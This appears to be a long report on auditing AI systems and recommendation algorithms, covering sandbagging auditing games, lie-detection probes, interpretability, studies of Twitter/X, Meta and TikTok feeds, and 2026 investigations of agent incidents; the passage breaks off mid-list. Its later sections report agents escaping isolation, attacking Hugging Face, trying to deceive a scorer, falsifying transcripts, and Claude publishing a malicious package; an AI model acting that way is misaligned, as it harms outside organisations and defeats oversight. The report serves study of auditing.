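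The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and mistook all three decoys for sandbaggers. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. A detector based on activations correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered it.

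The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. An auditor who can retrain a model may therefore be able to remove hidden underperformance without being able to tell which models were sandbagging. That would help a regulator measure a model's abilities, but the regulator also needs to know whether anyone concealed them.

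### When data or computing power can replace access

Companies resist giving auditors access to a model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used three tasks to test whether more queries or more computing power could make up for that missing access. In each task, the auditor trains a *probe*, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer the audit question. The researchers varied the number of queries, the size of the probe, and whether the probe received only the model's outputs or its internal layers as well.

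In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups. In the second, it had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Both tasks used more than a thousand small classifiers with five inputs. The third task was to detect lies told by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Scores for the last two tasks are the probability that the probe ranks a random dishonest case above a random honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

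| Task | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe | More internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Substituted answers | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | Score rises by about 0.19 in total |
| Lies | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts | First layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less |

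Data and computing power could replace access in the first task because the gap can be detected from enough outputs. They could not replace it in the second task, where a probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction stayed at 0.5 however many queries it had, because the dishonest developer had chosen a plausible answer. Layers near the input helped in that task because they still carried traces of the real query.

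Lie detection fell between the two. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with both the extra transcripts and internal access. Extra transcripts could make up for missing layers with Mistral's model, but generally not with the others.

These scores apply to lies like those in the training examples, which came from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge to a user with harmful aims, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra transcripts of the original kind tended to lower this score slightly, probably because the probe learned details specific to those lies. The extra transcripts added precision where the auditor already had coverage, as a longer log from the same policy does.

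None of the three tasks involves identifying what a system pursues, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data for later work. Still, their results give a regulator a reason to ask first what type of claim is in dispute. An auditor may need only a generous query allowance to check a claim about average outputs. Checking whether a company's reported answer is genuine may require internal access, which even a large query budget could not replace.

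### Interpretability in December 2026

*Interpretability* research tries to explain what happens inside a model, and a complete explanation would make claims about its goals much easier to check. The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable practical results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

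One of Lindsey's reasons is that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Transcripts are therefore becoming less useful as evidence just as auditors need them to explain incidents.

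Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't understand well.

The text descriptions often include false details. Given a passage about Korean royal records, for example, the tool may name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than specific claims, and that claims recurring across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the input text. There is usually nothing to check claims about a model's plans against.

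Interventions give better evidence than descriptions alone. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description of one activation, then converted the difference between the two descriptions back into a change in the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

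An experimenter with access to the two-button world could swap the buttons and watch how the model responds. An auditor with the weights can sometimes change what the model has registered about the buttons instead, which is a promising substitute for environment access. However, this was a toy experiment, and the behaviour depended heavily on the exact prompt. The auditor also has to know which belief to edit, and the model may respond differently to the edit than to a real change in its surroundings.

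### Somebody knew the answer

In all the auditing games, the organisers had planted what the auditors were looking for. This is the only way to mark the auditors' answers, but it makes the games differ from a real audit in several respects. The people who trained the Haiku model had put its hidden objective into documents, and Marks later wrote that this plausibly made the objective easier to bring out with every technique the researchers tried. Given an empty prompt, the model mentioned reward-model biases in 2.4% of its outputs, which he attributes to the way it was trained. Objectives that arise by accident during training may not be described in any document.

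Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so accidental objectives could be more diffuse and harder to find. Planted behavior could also be harder to detect than behavior that arises on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained underperformance directly into their sandbaggers, so the models never had to reason about it. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might resist detection more cleverly.

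*AuditBench* also counted an agent as successful only if it found the planted quirk. The models kept any quirks they had before the researchers altered them, so an agent could find a real fault and still fail. A real auditor would want to know about that fault and would have no list of known faults to check it against.

Detection also depends on how severe the defect is. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. This result doesn't give a detection rate for subtler defects, such as a recommender that has learned to prioritize minutes watched over satisfaction. To estimate that rate, researchers would need many models with such objectives and an independent way of knowing which models had them.

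## Field studies of recommendation algorithms

Outside researchers also run field studies, which, unlike simulations, observe recommenders while real people use them. The company still owns the system and can change it at any time, and few of these studies examine its internals. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one inspected source code, and its subject was not a recommender.

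### Five ways to study a platform from outside

A scripted account, or "sock puppet", is a program that poses as a user. The researcher decides what it follows and clicks, and records what the platform shows it. This works like query access to the live system, because the researcher can run two accounts that differ in one respect and compare their feeds. One such audit, which Bekavac and Mayer cite, found a right-leaning bias in the default timelines of new X accounts during the 2024 US presidential election. Because no person is behind the account, researchers can't use this method to learn how people respond to what they see.

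In data donation, real users let researchers collect what the platform showed them, often through a browser extension. Other extensions rearrange the feed before the user sees it. Platforms sometimes supply data to academics or run experiments with them, and X has published source code.

| Method | What the researcher controls | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | What the fake user follows, watches and clicks | Behaviour claims, and counterfactual claims about inputs the script can vary |
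| Donated data | Only the choice of volunteers | Record claims about what people saw, and behaviour claims about users like the volunteers |
| Re-ranking tools | The order in which real users see posts | Counterfactual claims about how users respond, which incentive claims also need |
| Data or experiments from the platform | Whatever the platform agrees to | Record and behaviour claims, and counterfactual claims if there is an experiment |
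| Published source code | Nothing | Record claims about the released code, and part of an incentive claim |

None of the five can by itself establish what an algorithm's goal is. That would take a retraining experiment like the one with the mouse and the cheese, which only the platform could run.

### Twitter's ranking against a chronological feed

The angry posts in a donated feed may reflect the user's choice of whom to follow as well as the algorithm's choice of what to show. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although people had long suspected the site's recommendations of leading them there. To account for users' own choices, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two feeds for the same person at the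 same moment.

In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the United States installed a Chrome extension that recorded the first ten tweets of their personalised feed, while an overlay kept them from reading the tweets. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data interface to collect the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, the political slant, any hostility towards the other political side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

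| Outcome | Personalised feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

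Participants therefore only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the chronological ones, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the personalised feed. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the collected tweets by what each person said they wanted, the top ten became less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because tweets from the reader's political opponents dropped out. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore also give people a larger share of views they already hold.

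The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm also affects the chronological feed, by influencing whom people follow and what authors learn to write, so that feed is not a neutral baseline. The comparison still supports the behaviour claim that, for these users in February 2023, Twitter's ranking put more angry and partisan tweets at the top than a chronological feed would have. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (August 2026) reported a similar finding from a newer study, that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

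Inferring an objective from this pattern is much harder. A ranker rewarded for anger would produce it, but so would one rewarded for replies, if angry tweets draw more replies, or one rewarded for minutes of use. The researchers expected the personalised feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. If a reasonable guess about the objective can lead to wrong predictions about behaviour, inferring the objective from behaviour needs other evidence too.

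### What X's source code disclosed

Some of that evidence appeared within weeks. On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found a standard system for predicting engagement. For each tweet, a model estimates the probability *p* that the user will take each of several actions. The score is the weighted sum

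*S* = Σ *w* · *p*,

where the sum runs over the actions and the weights *w* are the company's choice. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the main weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like.

Suppose one tweet has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has 5% and 4%. Counting only those two actions, the first scores 0.235 and the second 0.565, so the second ranks higher even though people are four times as likely to like the first. The formula has no term for anger, so if angry tweets rise because they attract replies, the anger is a by-product of rewarding replies. This is an incentive claim, and it fits what Milli and colleagues observed.

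Outside auditors could not check from the release whether angry tweets received higher predicted reply rates, because Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them. Narayanan attributes the withholding to users' privacy. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) likewise concludes that outsiders cannot replicate the central ranking model. Twitter kept the weights separate from the main code because engineers adjust them often, and it had already updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote. The weights in force during the February survey may have differed from the published ones.

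Even a simple rule in the code can be hard to interpret. The 2023 version of Twitter's code multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by two to four. Narayanan warns that this does not mean two to four times the audience, because the effect on reach depends on the user, the tweet and the feedback between users and the algorithm. Twitter could have measured the effect with an experiment, but a reader could not calculate it from the code.

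Bekavac and Mayer examined the update that X (formerly Twitter) released in September 2025. The repository has about 615,000 lines, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code that produced it. They also checked whether the released system still used each piece of code. At 13 points they reached something missing from the release, such as a model, a list or a setting. The most important gap for an audit of objectives is the values of the 30 ranking weights. The code sets them all to zero and X supplies the real values when the system runs, so a reader can see which actions the system predicts but not which of them it rewards.

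The release still contained three pipelines from 2023 that the 2025 system no longer ran, with 36 references to undefined settings. Checking for unused code prevented some false findings about practices X had abandoned by 2025, such as explicit boosts for paying subscribers. The ranking model still takes a subscriber's status as an input, but the code does not show whether that status raises or lowers a score.

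When X switches on post labelling by the language model Grok, one of the labels gives a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics and does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts it. But the system can also log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each viewer received, if X turns on a setting that is off by default. The published code cannot show whether advertising or some unreleased model uses those counts.

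In January 2026, X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised new releases every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X's (2026) description of the code, updated in May, still gives the score as a weighted sum, now over 15 predicted actions. Likes and reposts raise the score, while blocks, mutes and reports lower it. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, makes all the predictions, and X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". An auditor therefore has fewer rules to read, and more of the system's behaviour depends on the trained model. X included only a two-layer "mini" version of that model. Leibniz HBI, a German media research institute, had noted in January that the training data and the final model were missing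 (*Code of X’s Algorithm Published*).

In August 2026, X filled one of the largest gaps in its earlier release. TechCrunch, quoted by Slashdot, reported that the expanded release included the weights for different signals, the filters and the model configuration. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* also describes the added filter system for problematic content. Li and Gao note that the published weight for a reply fell from 13.5 to 5.0. An auditor can now tell which actions the published formula rewards and how that changed, but still has to trust that the live system uses the same values. Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

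Published code also lets researchers experiment on a reconstruction. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking, fitted a simulation to posts about the 2024 US election, and tested different scoring rules. In their data, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of engagement for low-credibility sources and 46% for high-credibility sources. The formula adds up the predicted engagement, so enough predicted likes and retweets can make up for a lack of replies. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage this gave low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until the model also predicted enough replies or quotes reduced the advantage considerably, with no loss of engagement.

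The result held in 46 robustness checks, so it is good evidence about the additive formula. The size of the effect on X itself is less certain, because Li and Gao had to supply their own prediction model and their own account of how users react, both of which every release had left out.

### Re-ranking a feed without the platform's help

Researchers can use a browser extension to change what users see and study how they react. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which Piccardi and colleagues did this, moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down people's feeds. Users who saw more of these posts became more hostile towards the other party, and users who saw fewer became less hostile.

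Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Their browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that a platform was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add items before the user saw them. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of the two also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added news from credible outlets, one replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and one recommended posts that went against political stereotypes.

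The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by an average of about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale across the five alternatives. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

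The rise on X is only about 19 seconds a day, but if it holds up, X's ranking was either not maximising active time or maximising it poorly, since the alternatives produced more of it on average. The first explanation would fit X's published formulas, which reward a mix of predicted actions. The inference from active time is uncertain, though, because the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so X may have been maximising time over all devices, and because the figure pools five different treatments.

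Such experiments need no permission from the platform, and they provide information about users that source code lacks. But they change the feeds of only a few thousand people, which is too few to change how authors write. They also do not retrain the platform's model, so they cannot show what it would learn from the new responses.

### When the platform can change the experiment

A platform can run much cleaner experiments than a browser extension can. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to run several with outside academics. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the academics chose the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they wrote.

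In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ordinary ranking. They found no significant effect on polarisation. On Facebook, the share of material from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, which suggested that Facebook's algorithm was protecting people from misinformation.

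Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the ranked feed had changed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The 2023 paper did not report them. Using a separate dataset that Meta had given researchers, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in the period from 3 November to the following March.

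If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was 59, a gap of 41%. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ranked feed's share would have been roughly 78 without them, and the gap 22%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began nearly six weeks into the experiment. However, Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, which would make the correction larger. They also note that the two studies measured untrustworthiness differently.

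Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions during the study. Meta and its academic partners also said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. The editors of *Science*, which had published the paper, did not think it needed a correction, but Thorp and Vinson (2024) drew readers' attention to the circumstances in *Context matters in social media*.

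These replies defend the researchers' independence, but the problem was the emergency measures, which could affect a finding without anyone censoring it. The experiment remains good evidence of how two feeds differed on Facebook in the autumn of 2020, but it is much weaker evidence of how Facebook's ranking behaves in an ordinary month, which is how many readers took it.

The academics had registered their plan in advance, so they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. Meta had made no commitment to keep the algorithm unchanged, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew it was under study could alter its algorithm to look better. They do not say that Meta did so, and the election gave it another obvious reason to make changes. An auditor in the same position would want a dated list of every change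 to the ranking, and a promise to keep the comparison system fixed or report any change to it.

Researchers also disagreed about the findings of a companion study, even though it used the platform's data. González-Bailón and colleagues reported that Facebook's ranking increased the political segregation of news. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, argued that the evidence did not show such an increase overall.

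### TikTok's code and its experiments

TikTok's arrangement in the United States relies on a company with inside access, Oracle. In January 2026 TikTok moved its US business into a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners. Under the plan announced then, the venture would store the recommender in Oracle's cloud and retrain it on American users' data, and Oracle would help review the source code. The main purpose was to assure the government that TikTok's Chinese parent company could not secretly steer what Americans see. Such a review can support claims about which code runs, what data trained it and who can change it. It would not establish whether the recommender is optimized for users' satisfaction or their viewing time, since a recommender free of foreign influence could be optimized for either.

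The company's own experiments may be more informative about that. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported on a confidential TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide. According to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026), the review showed that he was in a control group from which the company had withheld a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that the test began in 2021, affected about 15 million US users, and examined whether the feature reduced time spent on the app. New York's attorney general added the test to a lawsuit. TikTok confirmed that a share of users keeps the original version in some of its tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

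Scripted accounts could hardly have uncovered this test. Some would have landed in the control group and received different videos from the rest, and the researchers could not have known why. The internal document supports the claim that TikTok measured how a safety feature affected viewing time. This is evidence that viewing time mattered to the people deciding whether to release the feature, but not that the recommender itself optimizes for it. A regulator could judge how much viewing time mattered to them from the test results and what TikTok decided after seeing them.

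## Two investigations of AI agent incidents in 2026

A recommender's log records what the system did, but not why. Language model agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and reading the results, usually write out their reasoning as they go, so a motive can often be found in their transcripts. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. The investigations that followed both relied on transcripts, but they could support different claims because only Anthropic's researchers could still run the models that had carried out the break-ins.

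### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The company meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached its production systems.

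OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark had contributed.

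The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited written reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing over 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the activity, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The other 5% or so came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

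OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. In return, the investigators could state whether a redaction had removed something important. They wrote that none had, except where noted in the report. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest.

### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so they did not need the attack to get answers. They had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and concluded that the *scorer*, the program that marks each attempt, would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without using the specified weakness. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken through that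 weakness, so many agents had no honest way to pass. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of how it worked.

OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents feared, so any of them could have earned full marks by submitting the flag. An auditor who knew the real scoring rule but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain the attack, because it could not have raised any agent's score. The auditor might have inferred some other reward, such as one for breaking into computers. The agents' written reasoning explained the attack by showing that they falsely believed the check existed. An inference from behaviour alone has to assume what the agent expects its actions to achieve, and here it would have been wrong to assume that the agents knew the real scoring rule.

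To estimate how common each motive was, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. These analysts tagged every motive they found, so one attacker could have several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
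| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When an AI analyst had to choose one main reason for each attacker, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags in detail, and they warn that these two motives are often hard to separate. Many attackers had no clear idea of how Hugging Face would help and were looking for something worth sharing.

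This written reasoning deserves some weight for two reasons. First, the agents seem to have acted as if nobody would score it. They put great effort into disguising their actions, but a search of all the transcripts found no attempt to disguise the reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators suggest that this attitude may come from OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on written reasoning. Second, the agents' behaviour fits the stated motive. Before the attack, they had run elaborate experiments to find out what the scorer did and posted the results for the other agents.

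Some of those experiments also suggest that the agents wanted to help the group, since an agent that volunteered for one risked failing its own task. However, the organisers often recruited agents that had little time left, or that had already seen the flag and so expected the scorer to fail them anyway. Such agents had little to lose by volunteering, and one reasoned that its "own utility maybe already near zero". An OpenAI researcher offered a third explanation, that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. They may therefore have treated requests on the board as instructions. The transcripts fit all three explanations, and telling them apart would take experiments on the model.

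The agents' reasoning gives clearer evidence about whether they misunderstood their task. The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of it. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

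Before the investigators had 1,300 transcripts, OpenAI gave them about 80, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for keywords linked to steps of the intrusion. To see how much of the activity this set covered, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the transcripts for only three of these. OpenAI later found the transcripts for six of the fifteen. It then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

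OpenAI then used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. There were 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators sampled another 100 messages, and this time an AI analyst found the exact action that wrote 93 of them and the likely author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity that week. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, because with one message in 100 unattributed, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is about 95.3%. Many transcripts lack some passages, so the set captures a little over 90% of what those agents did on the board.

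Other auditors could use this method wherever two separate mechanisms have recorded the same events. If a company leaves out a transcript, the agent's messages remain on the board, but none of the supplied transcripts shows who wrote them. The check can't detect communication that bypassed the board, and the agents did exchange some files elsewhere. OpenAI also didn't copy the board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

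The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They relied on the times recorded when an agent happened to see a clock, and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds, but a few estimates were off by hours where clock readings were scarce.

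The investigators could not tell from 285 transcripts how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had the full set, they could follow whole projects from one agent to the next, and they discovered that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

The new rule also has a selection effect, because it leaves out every agent that never touched the board. This matters little for describing the participants, but it does matter for the seventh question, whether the benchmark contributed. The investigators answer that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that this search led them to the board. The participants' reasoning supports this account, but to measure the effect of impossible tasks, an auditor would also need to know how many of the other agents had such tasks and never looked for a way to cheat.

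### False entries and an unreliable reader

In at least 96 transcripts, just over 7%, an agent had falsified results, so the record showed something the listed command had not produced. The agents were preparing to make a cheat look like an honest solution. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, and in the examples they describe, the agent's reasoning discusses the test. They looked for subtler falsifications and found none. But their automated search missed at least one case they knew about, by the agent that had founded the board, and a more ambitious falsification would be harder to spot.

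Methods that learn from logs generally assume that the system under study does not write false entries in its own record. The agents in this case did write false entries, because they expected an automated reader to grade their transcripts and tried to change what it would see. An auditor who announces that transcripts will decide the outcome could give a capable agent the same reason to falsify them.

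The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with some serious errors. It overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart, and in another task it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model lied to them, but were not confident they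 would have noticed. They add that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

### What the terms left out

The agreement excluded three topics that METR's earlier outline for such investigations included: how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it, whether the agents would have behaved worse under other circumstances, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal inquiry.

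OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though it had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Some of the earlier evidence was gone because OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the server on 6 July, which erased the messages on an older board. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July.

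Critics argued that three people working for six days was far too little, and that OpenAI had chosen the period, withheld the main model and kept the right to redact. Some refused to call the report independent because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access that air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly because they couldn't see the transcripts in which the agents first began to coordinate.

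The investigators had anticipated part of this. They acknowledge in their report that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also note that OpenAI answered their questions openly and twice invited them back to address gaps they had identified, and they consider the exercise a strong precedent.

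The case of the 285 transcripts supports both sides. If the investigators had stopped after the first visit, they would have described the incident from transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which covered less than a third of the activity. They discovered this because OpenAI had also given them the full message board, and OpenAI then corrected the problem. The missing model is a more lasting problem, because more transcripts would not show what the agents would have done if, for example, someone had told them that the scorer never reads transcripts.

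### Claude and the simulated internet

Anthropic could run that kind of experiment on its own models. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth incident. In each test, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

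The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which was tasked with breaking into a fictional company. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and waited for the target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these companies leaked its credentials, which Claude used to enter the company's live database.

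In July, Anthropic explained the attacks as an honest mistake, saying that Claude appeared to have taken real targets for part of the simulation. It based this explanation on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude regularly called the internet simulated. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew this explanation. Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said it believed.

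The researchers had first tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. They showed each command result from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original transcript, the model's reasoning had clearly treated a result as evidence of the real internet only three times, or about 1%. It had treated 72% as simulated and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

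Anthropic concludes that the context had biased the model's reading of the evidence. The two figures are not quite comparable, though, because the separate copies were answering a direct question, while the original model commented unprompted. The original model also had a reasonable basis for doubt, since it had been told that there was no internet connection. The gap between the figures shows that the model could recognise the signs when it saw them one at a time, but does not explain why it discounted them during the task.

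The researchers then paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after committing to the PyPI plan, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. An auditor who asked only once, late in the task, would therefore have received a confident and misleading answer. The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answers as private notes (27%) than in ordinary answers (13%).

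### Resampling

Answers to questions are still the model's own account of itself. *Resampling* tests that account against what the model does, and works in five steps:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before an important decision, and discard everything after it.
2. Change one thing that the model has already read, such as the result of its last command. Keep an unedited version for comparison.
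3. Restart the model from that point many times. In the longer runs, another model invents the results of any new commands.
4. Have a grader, usually also an AI model, record what the restarted model does each time.
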